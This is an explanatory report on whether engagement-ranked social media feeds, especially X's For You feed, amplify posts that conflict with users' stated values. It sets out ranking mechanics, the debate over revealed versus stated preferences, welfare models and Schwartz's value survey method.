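# Measuring whether engagement-trained social media feeds amplify content that conflicts with users' stated values

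## How feeds are ranked and what users can say about them

A social media feed is the stream of posts that a user scrolls through on a platform such as Facebook, Instagram or X (Twitter until 2023). Many platforms once put the newest post at the top. Most large ones now order posts by predicting whether each user will like, share, reply to or linger on them. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, date the change to 2016 for Instagram and Twitter and to 2021 for Reddit. Their paper grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

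A ranker is the system that scores posts for one user and puts them in order. Critics worry that rankers trained on engagement favour attention-grabbing posts that conflict with what users would say they value. Researchers outside the companies test this with audits, in which they collect what a platform showed people and compare it with some reference point. Two audits supply much of the evidence. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 US users of X in the autumn of 2024 with those users' general values in life. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about individual tweets.

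### From request to feed

In January 2026, X published code for the ranker behind its For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts users follow with posts from accounts they don't follow. X has updated the code since, and Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that the August release included the filters for problematic content. X (2026) described the ranking steps in the documentation for its May release.

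When a user opens the feed, X's servers look up what the user recently liked, replied to and shared, and whom the user follows. They then gather candidate posts from two places. One is a store of recent posts from followed accounts. The other is a search across the whole platform, in which one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another turns each post into a list of the same length, and the search returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts or with keywords that the user has blocked or muted.

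What remains goes to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. For every candidate it estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of a range of actions. The May documentation lists fifteen. Most are welcome to the author, such as a like, a reply, a repost, a click or a pause to read, but four are not: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The ranker combines these estimates in a weighted sum:

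score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

In an invented example, a feed gives a like a weight of 1, a repost 5 and "not interested" −20. Post A has a 20% chance of a like from this user, a 2% chance of a repost and a 1% chance of "not interested", so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.10. Post B has a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a repost and a 0.1% chance of "not interested", so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.18. B ranks above A although the user is half as likely to like it. The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, so a thousand likes from other people add nothing directly to the score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial, AI-assisted reading of the later 2026 code, covers the point about single-viewer predictions in detail.

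X then lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, adjusts the scores of posts from strangers, sorts the list and keeps the highest-scoring posts. A last check removes spam, deleted posts and violent material. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the later code makes about sixty predictions per post and narrows a few thousand candidates to 50, then to the 35 the user receives.

After the posts arrive, the user's actions join the history that the ranker uses for the next request, and engineers train later versions of the model on such records. X reports that it has removed every hand-written feature from the system and relies on the transformer to learn from engagement what is relevant to each user. A ranker built this way has much more information about what people do than about what they think of it afterwards.

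Users of X can also open a Following feed, which holds only posts from accounts they follow. Epstein and colleagues used this feed to collect users' in-network inventory, which is the set of posts from followed accounts that the ranker could have shown them, whether or not it did.

### What "engagement-trained" means

Engagement is any recorded action on a post, and Cunningham and colleagues count time spent looking at it as well as clicks and comments. A feed is engagement-trained when its models learned from records of such actions and it scores posts mainly by predicting them. Such a feed relies on revealed preferences, the economists' term for wants inferred from what people do. As Milli and colleagues put it, the ranker treats engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it.

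Cunningham and colleagues separate platforms' objectives into four levels: company-wide goals, team goals over six to twelve months, the measures that decide whether a new feature launches after a week or two of testing, and the terms in the ranking formula itself. Predicted engagement dominates the formula, but at the higher levels the aim is more often retention, meaning that people choose to come back. The common charge that platforms "maximise engagement" conflates these objectives. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, describes how platforms test changes to the feed against counts of daily and monthly active users.

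Ranking by predicted engagement does increase use of a platform. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed, time spent fell by 3% in ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. In longer experiments in 2020, chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, caution that each comparison was with the full ranker, which contains many terms besides predicted engagement.

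Some of those terms are quality scores, such as those for clickbait or spam, which are the same for a post no matter who is looking at it. Others come from surveys. Bernstein and colleagues recount that Facebook began asking users their opinion of particular posts and built models to push down posts that people would click on but dislike. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used survey answers in this way. They have to predict most of the answers because few users ever see a survey. The predictions are rough, with one platform reporting a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual responses.

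Such signals can reduce engagement at first and increase it later. When YouTube lowered the rank of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed many quality terms for a random set of users, who were more active after a month and less active after two years. But there are limits to how much engagement a company will give up. Facebook dropped a plan to demote posts that its users judged "bad for the world" because, according to Bernstein and colleagues, the change reduced how much people used the site.

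The mixture also changes often. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported Musk's October announcement of models that better predict how long users look at a post and whether they finish reading it. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the public code from December 2026, listed five successive values since August for the "not interested" weight alone. Any audit therefore describes a ranker as it stood on certain dates, and the two main audits predate the current code.

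### What users can say

Engagement is one kind of evidence about what people want. An alternative is to ask them, but different ways of asking can produce different answers.

The broadest question is about general values, which are a person's priorities in life, such as caring for others or keeping to tradition. Epstein and colleagues used a list of these from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A stated preference is much narrower. Milli and colleagues measured it by asking users, for each tweet in the study, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Ideal preferences are what people wish they wanted. A man who enjoys celebrity gossip and would say yes to more of it may still wish he didn't enjoy it.

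Finally, users can express preferences through the product itself by following or muting accounts, pressing "show less", or changing a setting. Some newer tools give them more control. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the network Bluesky that lets users inspect and alter their own ranking.

One person can give four different answers without being confused. A woman who ranks caring for others as her top value might want to see reports of cruelty in nursing homes because she cares about the residents, even though the events in those posts are the opposite of caring. She might also press "show less" on a charity appeal because it is the tenth that week, and still wish she had more patience with appeals. An audit based on her general values might score the nursing-home posts as a conflict, while one based on her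 post-by-post answers would count them as a success. Both results can be correct because the audits measure different things, so a claim that a feed conflicts with "what users say they want" should specify which question the users answered.

The methods also differ in which users they cover. A platform can survey a random sample of users about a random sample of posts. Buttons and settings record only the preferences of people who use them, and Cunningham and colleagues report that usage is often low. Likes have the same problem, since a small share of users often produces most of the engagement. Likes are also ambiguous. Someone who likes a photograph of a singer at the Grammys may like the singer, the ceremony or the dress, and a survey question can distinguish between these.

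People may answer a survey with what they think the researcher hopes to hear, or give answers that predict little about what they later do, so economists have usually trusted behaviour more. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this tradition but expect a survey answer to be more considered than a click.

The "not interested" button lets users state a preference, but the ranker handles it exactly as it handles a like, as an action to predict and weigh. Its weight was high in Twitter's 2023 formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* therefore concluded that users could improve their feeds by spending some time using the button, but still called for more explicit controls.

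### Amplification and its baseline

A claim that a ranker favours some kind of post requires a stated baseline for comparison. Amplification is how much more often that kind of post appears in the ranked feed than its share of the baseline would predict. The choice of baseline can reverse the finding, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a user's For You feed one evening holds 20 posts, all from accounts the user follows, and six of them (30%) are about politics. Over the whole day, 20% of the posts from those accounts were political. In the last hour, though, a televised debate prompted a burst of posts from the journalists among those accounts, and 40% of the newest posts were political. Across the whole platform, the share was 10%.

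| Baseline | Political share of the baseline | Feed share divided by baseline share |
|---|---|---|
| All the day's posts from followed accounts | 20% | 1.5 |
| Newest posts from followed accounts | 40% | 0.75 |
| All posts on the platform | 10% | 3 |

The ranker has amplified politics by half, cut it by a quarter or tripled it, depending on the baseline, and all three figures are correct. The platform-wide baseline mixes the ranker's effect with the user's decision to follow journalists. The other two baselines, the in-network inventory and a newest-first feed, hold that decision fixed, but the newest-first baseline depends on who happened to be posting when the user opened the app. Epstein and colleagues used the in-network inventory and estimated how the values expressed in a post relate to its promotion from that inventory into the For You feed. Milli and colleagues used the newest-first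 baseline.

Even a good baseline can't show whether users want the posts a ranker amplifies. A ranker that picks out the more emotional posts from the accounts someone follows may be exploiting a reflex, or it may be finding the posts that person would have chosen by hand. Milli and colleagues raise this objection to earlier audits, which is why they surveyed their participants about every tweet.

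Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one also does not isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because the ranked feed reflects quality scores and filters too. In the 2020 experiments, a chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading such results as evidence that engagement favours quality, since those rankers included quality terms.

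An audit of whether a feed conflicts with its users' values therefore needs a record of the feed, a baseline and a statement from the user. Published code cannot replace the record. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said that the January release lacked the transparency they would need to understand how X works in practice. The model packaged with the May release was a miniature. Both audit teams instead asked participants to install a browser extension that copied the posts from their feeds. The statement has to come from the same participants, because a record and a baseline can show that a ranker amplifies angry posts, or posts about tradition, but not whether the person reading them minds.

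## Two views of what engagement reveals

The audit teams surveyed their participants because they doubted that engagement shows what people value. Many people who build feeds think it does, or comes close enough. If so, a mismatch between a feed and its users' stated values may reflect a fault in the questionnaire. Otherwise, a ranker can get better at predicting what people do while serving them worse.

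### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists usually prefer choices to stated opinions as evidence of what people value, because choosing one thing means giving up another. A woman who spends ten minutes on a feed gives up ten minutes of something else, which is some evidence that she valued the feed more. She gives up nothing by ticking "very important" beside "caring for others" on a survey. Relying on choices also spares the economist from deciding what is good for her. If she scrolls past a report on housing policy to watch a video of a man falling off a paddleboard, then on this view she preferred the video, and an outsider needs more than his own taste to argue otherwise.

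Some platform engineers argue the same way. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) describes engineers who think that engagement reveals what users prefer and that a separate judgement of quality is paternalistic. Cunningham, a former Facebook employee and the workshop paper's lead author, adds that platforms have often asked users directly about content they call sensitive, such as nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics, and have often been disappointed to learn that users feel fairly positive about it. Critics of engagement seldom mention this finding. In Cunningham's experience, the answers to most such survey questions correlate highly with engagement. If people say they want roughly what they click on, a company that hides it is overruling both their stated preferences and their behaviour.

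Behavioural data is also plentiful, because every session produces it without effort from the user, while a rating requires the user to stop and think. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) argues against relying on behaviour alone, but concedes that behaviour predicts future behaviour very well and that recommendations built on it get a better response in many applications. The paper cites an observation, from experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that behavioural signals beat explicit ones "almost always".

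Survey answers are scarcer than engagement data, and they depend on the wording. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that asking users whether a post angers them often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger others. Nearly everyone picks 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding". Predicting the missing answers adds more error. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers.

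In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta tested how much survey answers improve predictions of behaviour. They surveyed users of a video feed in 18 countries immediately after a video appeared. They asked some users whether the video was worth their time, others how well it matched their interests, and others how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The team then tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model that used only the platform's records was right 78% of the time. Adding the "worth your time" answers left accuracy at 78%, and adding the answers about interests raised it to 78.2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Adding the stated likelihood of returning raised it to 83%.

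Knowing what people thought of a video gave Meta almost no new information about whether they would return, as a defender of engagement would expect. One question did reveal something about people's plans that their clicks had not, but it was itself about behaviour. Returning the next day is also a poor test of whether someone is glad to have returned.

Whether users keep returning to an app over months is better evidence of what they value than whether they click on a post. An impulse explains a late-night click better than it explains opening the app every morning for three months. Cunningham reports that company leaders would give up a lot of engagement to have more people come back, but that they seldom have to choose between the two. In long-running comparisons with chronological feeds, engagement ranking typically raises the number of daily active users by 1% to 9%.

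Defenders can also answer the complaint that clicks are mindless, because platforms can rank by better behavioural data. In 2012, YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose over the long term. Workshop participants generally agreed that more active kinds of engagement matter most for retention. Long comments are better signs than short ones, and bookmarks and follows are better signs than likes.

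The companies' public statements go further than this evidence. Meta says its ranking helps ensure that people see the content "most valuable to them". In a Lawfare article, a group that included Instagram policy staff objected that critics who focus solely on engagement miss the other signals in these systems, including answers to user surveys. The objection is fair as a description of the rankers, but it is an odd defence of engagement, since a company fully confident that behaviour shows what users value would not need to survey them.

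When a user likes or comments on a post, the platform also becomes more valuable to other users, and Cunningham reports that platforms will therefore give up a little retention to get more engagement. This complicates treating engagement as the viewer's preference, because a high weight on replies may partly reflect the interests of people who want replies rather than the viewer's.

### How engagement can rise while welfare falls

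*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) states the opposing view most exactly, in a mathematical model. The paper introduces the model with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. Like the host, the platform in the model is trying only to make its users happy, but it mistakenly judges their happiness by what they consume.

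The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts the reflective self's interests as the user's real ones. The user views posts one at a time. After each post the impulsive self reacts first. If the post appealed to it, the user goes on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

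- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time it takes to view one post.
- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- p is the probability that a post triggers the impulse to see another. They call this moreishness.

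A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested and gains v − W from each post. Interest survives each post with probability q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until a post fails to trigger the impulse. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average. Each of them brings the reflective self nothing and costs it W. Adding the phases together gives:

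posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it can foresee the second phase. If welfare would be negative, the user stays away, and engagement and welfare are both zero.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants to see ten posts. The platform then tries feeds that differ only in moreishness.

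| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

When p rises from 0 to 0.8, the user views 40% more posts and is 40% worse off. The ten posts the user wanted are still worth 10 in total, but the four extra ones reduce the user's welfare by 4. The platform can see only the middle column, where every change looks like an improvement until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this resembles heavy users who announce one day that they are deleting their accounts. They also prove that, when only moreishness varies, the feed that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero welfare.

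Engagement can also rise because the feed serves the user better. If the platform keeps p at 0 and finds posts that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, raising q to about 0.93, the user again views 14 posts, but welfare rises to 14. Records of session length would look much the same whether the user's welfare had risen by 4 units or fallen by 4.

The model also shows that retention data can reveal harm, but only through users who were close to leaving. The user in the table opens the app just as often at a welfare of 6 as at 10, so a count of active users would miss the loss. A second user might have better things to do, with a W of 1.5. When p is 0, this user views ten posts and has a welfare of 5. When p is 0.8, this user's welfare would be −1, so they stay away, and the pair's total viewing falls from 20 posts to 14. A platform whose users have few good alternatives could therefore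 make them much worse off before retention fell.

In the model, more moreish posts can leave the user better off if they are also more enjoyable. Suppose v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user is then best off with p at about 0.68, viewing 12 posts for a welfare of nearly 15. Engagement and welfare rise together up to that point, but a platform guided by engagement would keep raising p to about 0.95, where the user views almost 30 posts and gains nothing.

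The problem can also arise without an impulsive self. A user who wants to fix a tap might watch 20 slow videos when ten good ones would have done. If the slow videos have a value per post (v) of 1.4, a span (q) of 0.95 and no moreishness (p = 0), the user watches twice as many and gets a welfare of 8 instead of 10. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best feed, it either is more moreish or has both a longer span and a lower value per post.

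In the same theory, the feed that maximises engagement is close to the best one if no post is very moreish and all posts have about the same value. For example, if p is never above 0.1, values are within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed is ten posts long, the user loses at most about 1.2 units. The model can't show whether a platform's posts meet these conditions.

The model's conclusion depends on which self's preferences it counts as welfare. A defender of revealed preference could reply that people make unrealistically austere plans and that the evening's scrolling shows what they enjoy. By assumption, the posts in the second phase are worth nothing to the user. If they were worth even half of W, the loss at p = 0.8 would be 2 rather than 4. The model also measures engagement as the number of posts viewed, while rankers such as X's predict likes, replies and a dozen other actions. The model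 proves that engagement and welfare can diverge on a well-intentioned platform, but it does not establish how often they do.

To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how long they want to spend on it and compare the answers with how long they stay. The user in the table at p = 0.8 would want to see ten posts but would see 14. The platform could also survey people at the end of sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the posts are probably both valuable and moreish. These surveys need far less data than a ranker does, because the company uses them only to check whether it can trust engagement for a certain kind of content.

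### Automatic and deliberate choices

Experimental evidence indicates that quick choices differ from slow ones in a way that a ranker can learn. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied the tendency to favour people of one's own group. They proposed that people discriminate more when they act automatically, so an algorithm trained on such behaviour should discriminate more than one trained on deliberate behaviour.

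In one model, the chance that someone clicks on a post depends on u, how much they want the post, and b, a bias against posts from other groups that is larger when they are in a hurry. The chance is a function of u for posts by members of the user's own group and of u × (1 − b) for posts by others. As an invented example, suppose u is 1 for every post and the user clicks on 73% of own-group posts. The user then clicks on 71% of out-group posts when unhurried (b = 0.1) and 65% when rushed (b = 0.4). The gap is modest, but a feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks alone, with no other information about them, would put every own-group post above every out-group post, even though the user wants them all equally. It would also learn the bias from some users and apply it to others who have none.

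In the laboratory, Agan and colleagues asked participants to choose among films that strangers had recommended. They randomly assigned each stranger a name that signalled membership of the participant's own group or another. Participants favoured their own group, and those who were rushed did so more strongly. A recommender trained on the rushed participants' choices was also more biased than one trained on the unhurried participants' choices. Because the researchers chose at random whom to rush, this is good evidence that haste caused the difference.

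They then looked for the same pattern on Facebook, comparing its News Feed with People You May Know, the feature that suggests new friends. Users reported that they scroll through posts more automatically than they choose friends. Their ratings of how much they wanted to see each post correlated positively with the News Feed's ranking, so engagement did carry some information about what they wanted to see. But among posts that users wanted to see equally, the News Feed ranked those by friends of their own race higher. Own-group posts from the quarter that users least wanted to see ranked nearly as high as out-group posts from the next quarter up. People You May Know had no detectable bias. The results were similar in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims.

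Users may have exaggerated how much they wanted to see posts from the other group, which would make a fair ranking look biased. Agan and colleagues respond that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that the same exaggeration should have produced an apparent bias in People You May Know. The comparison between the two features is still weaker evidence than the laboratory experiment. The features differ in many ways besides how automatically people use them, and Agan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see how either one works internally.

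A ranker could learn other social reflexes in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Brady and Van Bavel, which found that each additional moral-emotional word in a Twitter message made people 12% more likely to share it. Another 2021 study, of Facebook and Twitter, found that people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. A ranker that predicts shares would tend to promote both kinds of post. But these figures measure sharing, and someone may share an outrageous post after careful thought, so they don't show whether people would rather not have seen such posts.

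Ekstrand and Willemsen consider two reasons why a person might say one thing and do another. The person may not understand their own desires, in which case a recommender does well to ignore what they say. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case a recommender that follows their behaviour will entrench it. A platform can't tell from behavioural data which explanation is correct, because the behaviour is the same in both cases. Ekstrand and Willemsen mention a speech by Netflix's Neil Hunt, who pointed out that his company's main measure, whether people watch films, can't distinguish someone who values the service from someone addicted to it. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a general fault in which designers build algorithms that predict clicks while hoping that they will identify preferences.

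Interviews suggest that some users have this complaint. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, spoke to 20 US social media users aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed the ranking, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality. Kim and colleagues wanted to understand this gap rather than measure how common it is, so they excluded four people who didn't show it. The study therefore doesn't show whether such dissatisfied users are typical.

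### What platforms know from the inside

Companies can compare what users do with what they say on a larger scale than any outside team can. Some of the results have become public through leaked documents, court cases and company statements. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". According to Social Media Today, Pinterest has said that ranking purely for engagement can promote low-quality or even harmful material. Both companies made these statements despite having strong reasons to believe that engagement is a good guide.

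Cunningham and colleagues collected further cases. In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and compared the answers with how many people the posts had reached. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, "bad for the world" answers were more common than average and "good for the world" answers were less common. The following year, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health posts differently from other posts, which suggests that their staff trust engagement less on those subjects.

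Yet calling a post "bad for the world" is not the same as saying "I don't want to see this". Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose the wording because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham describes this practice as common, explaining that platforms want less sensitive content but don't want to be seen judging it, so they try several survey questions and keep one whose answers justify the change. A survey chosen this way is weak evidence of what users want, even if many of them answer it.

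Much of the other evidence against engagement has a similar limitation. Many studies find that engaging posts are more often clickbait, spam or false, but these are judgements of quality, not reports of what viewers want. In Cunningham's table of the correlations he has seen, engagement goes with lower quality, but also with higher retention and with what users say they want. What they say they want is roughly unrelated to quality. If he is right, a feed full of poor journalism might be giving its readers what they would ask for, and an audit that scored only accuracy or civility would not detect this.

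He explains the pattern by pointing out that engagement measures immediate appeal. That works for a joke or a photograph, since most of what matters about it is apparent at once. But a headline can be fascinating and false, and readers often can't tell when it is. If honest publishers choose their most clickable true stories while dishonest ones choose from everything they could make up, the most clickable headlines will be disproportionately false. This holds even if readers learn to be sceptical, because an intriguing headline always has some chance of being true and so still attracts clicks.

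Platforms' own records can also be misleading. If a ranker penalises low-quality posts, the ones that still reach users will mostly have exceptionally high predicted engagement. Low quality and high engagement will then go together among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated in the full pool. Cunningham and colleagues note this problem but report that workshop participants often had enough other evidence to believe that the negative relationship between quality and engagement was real.

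Cases in which a company changed the ranking and measured the result are more useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to its "worth your time" survey when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, it made more use of negative feedback, such as taps on the X that hides a post. "Worth your time" scores rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content became 8% to 10% less common. These results imply that Facebook had been underusing information that users were willing to provide.

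It is less clear whether such changes also benefit the platforms. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but in 2024 there was no clear public evidence of this. Bakhshi and colleagues have since provided some. They trained a model to predict which users would say they were likely to return for similar posts, and used it to raise or lower videos in Meta's ranking for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, a gain only just distinguishable from zero. "Not interested" taps fell by 2.6% and reports of objectionable content by 1.4%. Small gains matter to a company with billions of users, but two weeks is too short to establish that users were better off. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reported that the use of surveys as ranking signals was still "far from pervasive".

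Asking people about their lives in general doesn't settle the dispute either. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after changing its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. It found no difference in general well-being between people who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Ranking changes typically shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A feed might have little effect on well-being, or its effects might take longer than six months or spread to people outside the test group. Questions about specific posts are more sensitive to ranking changes, which is one reason auditors use them.

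### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about how to judge whether a feed serves its users. Defenders of engagement treat return visits as evidence that it does. Critics want users' considered judgement, but that could mean their general values, their opinion of each post, or how much time they wish they had spent on the feed. Of these, general values are the furthest from any particular choice. Someone who trusts behaviour will want to know whether questionnaire answers about those values predict anything before accepting that a feed conflicts with them.

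The two sides also tend to use different baselines. Tests of retention compare engagement ranking with a chronological feed, and engagement ranking usually retains more users. Critics mostly compare it with a better ranking that nobody has yet built. A ranker could improve on chronological order and still fall well short of what the same posts would allow. In the model, for example, the user gains 6 units from a feed that could have provided 10.

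Milli and colleagues found a mismatch of sorts on Twitter, where the ranker amplified hostile tweets that users said made them feel worse. Such a mismatch could come from impulse, as in the models, in which case people would choose differently if they slowed down. But people also reply to posts because they disagree with them, and may do so deliberately. If the ranker counts each of those replies as a request for more, the mismatch comes from how it interprets a considered choice, and slowing people down wouldn't help.

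The remedy depends on the cause. If replies are misleading, a platform can give them less weight and still rely on behaviour, much as YouTube did when it began to count watch time as well as clicks. If people act against their own considered wishes, reweighting their actions may not reveal those wishes, and the platform has to ask users what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend doing both, using surveys to identify the kinds of content that make engagement misleading and behavioural data to rank the rest.

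## Measuring values in people and in posts

To test whether a feed conflicts with its users' general values, researchers have to measure what each person values and which values each post expresses. They then calculate an alignment score, the rank correlation between the person's ordering of values and the ordering found in the feed, or in what the ranker amplifies. The score is 1 when the two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. In their audit of X, Epstein and colleagues call a negative score "value misalignment". Even a feed of cheerful posts about luxury watches could score below zero for someone who puts humility first.

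The audit uses a list of 19 values. For two orderings of 19 items without ties, the formula is:

alignment score = 1 − Σd² / 1,140

Here d is the difference between a value's places in the two orders. If the orders match except that the first and last values are swapped, d is 18 for both and the score is 1 − 648/1,140, or 0.43.

### Nineteen values in a circle

Schwartz defines a value as a broad goal that guides someone's choices in many situations. Obedience, for example, can matter at home, at work and among strangers. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) traces his theory to a 1992 survey of 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, from which Schwartz identified ten basic values. The refined theory of 2012 has 19 values and draws on answers from 6,059 people in ten countries. It arranges the values in a circle and groups them into four clusters.

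| Cluster | Shared aim | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence and new experience | Self-directed thought, self-directed action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | One's own success and standing | Achievement, dominance, resources, face |
| Conservation | Order, safety and continuity | Personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity, interpersonal conformity, humility |
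| Self-transcendence | The welfare of others | Dependability, caring, universal concern, preservation of nature, tolerance |

The rows follow the order of the circle, where tolerance, the last value in the last row, is next to self-directed thought, the first value in the first row. Hedonism, face and humility are on the borders between clusters. Some of the names are misleading. "Conservation" does not refer to protecting nature, which belongs to another cluster. "Face" means guarding one's public image, and "resources" means the power that wealth brings. "Caring" applies to the people someone is close to, while "universal concern" applies to everyone.

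Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle have compatible motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, someone who accepts a promotion that requires moving away from an ailing parent puts achievement ahead of caring. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) chose Schwartz's list for ranking feeds mainly because of these trade-offs, since a feed that shows more of one thing must show less of another. They accept that other systems, such as Moral Foundations Theory, could be used instead.

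An alignment score ignores where values sit on the circle. Suppose a feed's ranking of values matches a user's except that two values next to each other in the ranking are swapped. The score drops slightly if those values are caring and dependability, and by the same amount if they are caring and dominance, even though caring and dominance are opposed. *Whose Values?* acknowledges this and suggests that later measures could account for the angle between values.

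### Asking people what they value

The standard survey for the 19 values is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes an imaginary person who considers something important, such as looking after those close to them. Respondents rate how much this person resembles them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

Some people agree with nearly everything, so Schwartz's scoring method subtracts each person's average answer from their score on every value, which psychologists call centring. Suppose a woman's answers average 5.0 over all 57 items and 5.7 over the three about caring, while a man's average 3.8 and 4.5. After centring, both score +0.7 on caring, which means it is equally important to them relative to their other values. Centred scores can run from −5 to 5. Centring matters when researchers compare one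 person with another, but it can't change an alignment score, because subtracting the same number from all 19 of a person's scores doesn't change their order.

Centring also doesn't correct answers that flatter the respondent. People may rank caring too high if they think it reflects well on them. Suppose a woman reports caring as her most important value when it is really her fifth, so that four others each drop a place. Her reported order still has a rank correlation of 0.98 with her real one, but if the feed ranks caring last and those four values around the middle, her alignment score falls by about 0.07. The average score for amplification on X was −0.150, so this error could account for a good part of it if most participants made it.

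The other familiar weakness is that people don't always act on the values they report. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research by Schwartz in which people's priorities predicted cooperation, voting and contact with other social groups. They also ran a test closer to social media, giving 47 X users the questionnaire and then 19 sliders for choosing how much of each value they wanted in their feeds. Slider settings correlated positively with questionnaire scores for 94% of the users. The average correlation was 0.39, so the questionnaire accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in a typical user's choices. Filling in the questionnaire first may also have made users' choices more consistent with their answers.

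Such questionnaires do predict something about feeds, but only loosely, and some of the mismatch has good reasons. One person whom Jahanbakhsh and colleagues interviewed cared about preserving nature but turned down the slider for that value because they expected Twitter users to amplify the worst of the discussion. A feed with few posts about nature would give this person what they asked for but lower their alignment score.

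People also rank their values in similar orders. In a separate experiment with 141 X users, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ranked posts by each participant's four highest values among those expressed in the feed. These included self-directed thought for 84 participants but dominance for only 4. A feed with plenty of self-directed thought and little dominance would therefore tend to score well for most people, including those who had never seen it. To find out whether a feed suits its own user, an auditor would have to check whether it matches that user's values better than a stranger's.

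### Collecting judgements about posts

Value expression is how strongly a post supports a given value, as judged by a reader or a model on a scale from 0 to 6. Audits need a model because feeds contain too many posts for people to score by hand. For *Whose Values?*, Epstein and colleagues collected 265,442 posts from 281 US users of X in May 2024. They had people rate a sample and then trained a model to imitate the ratings.

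The researchers kept public posts in English and used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to remove posts that were hard to understand or unsuitable for a workplace, which left 87,446 posts. For each user and each value, they then looked for a post that GPT-4o had scored 4 or higher on that value, so that rare values would appear often enough to study. The sample is therefore clearer and richer in values than a real feed. The clarity check alone removed 37% of the posts it examined, and a model may do worse on posts like those.

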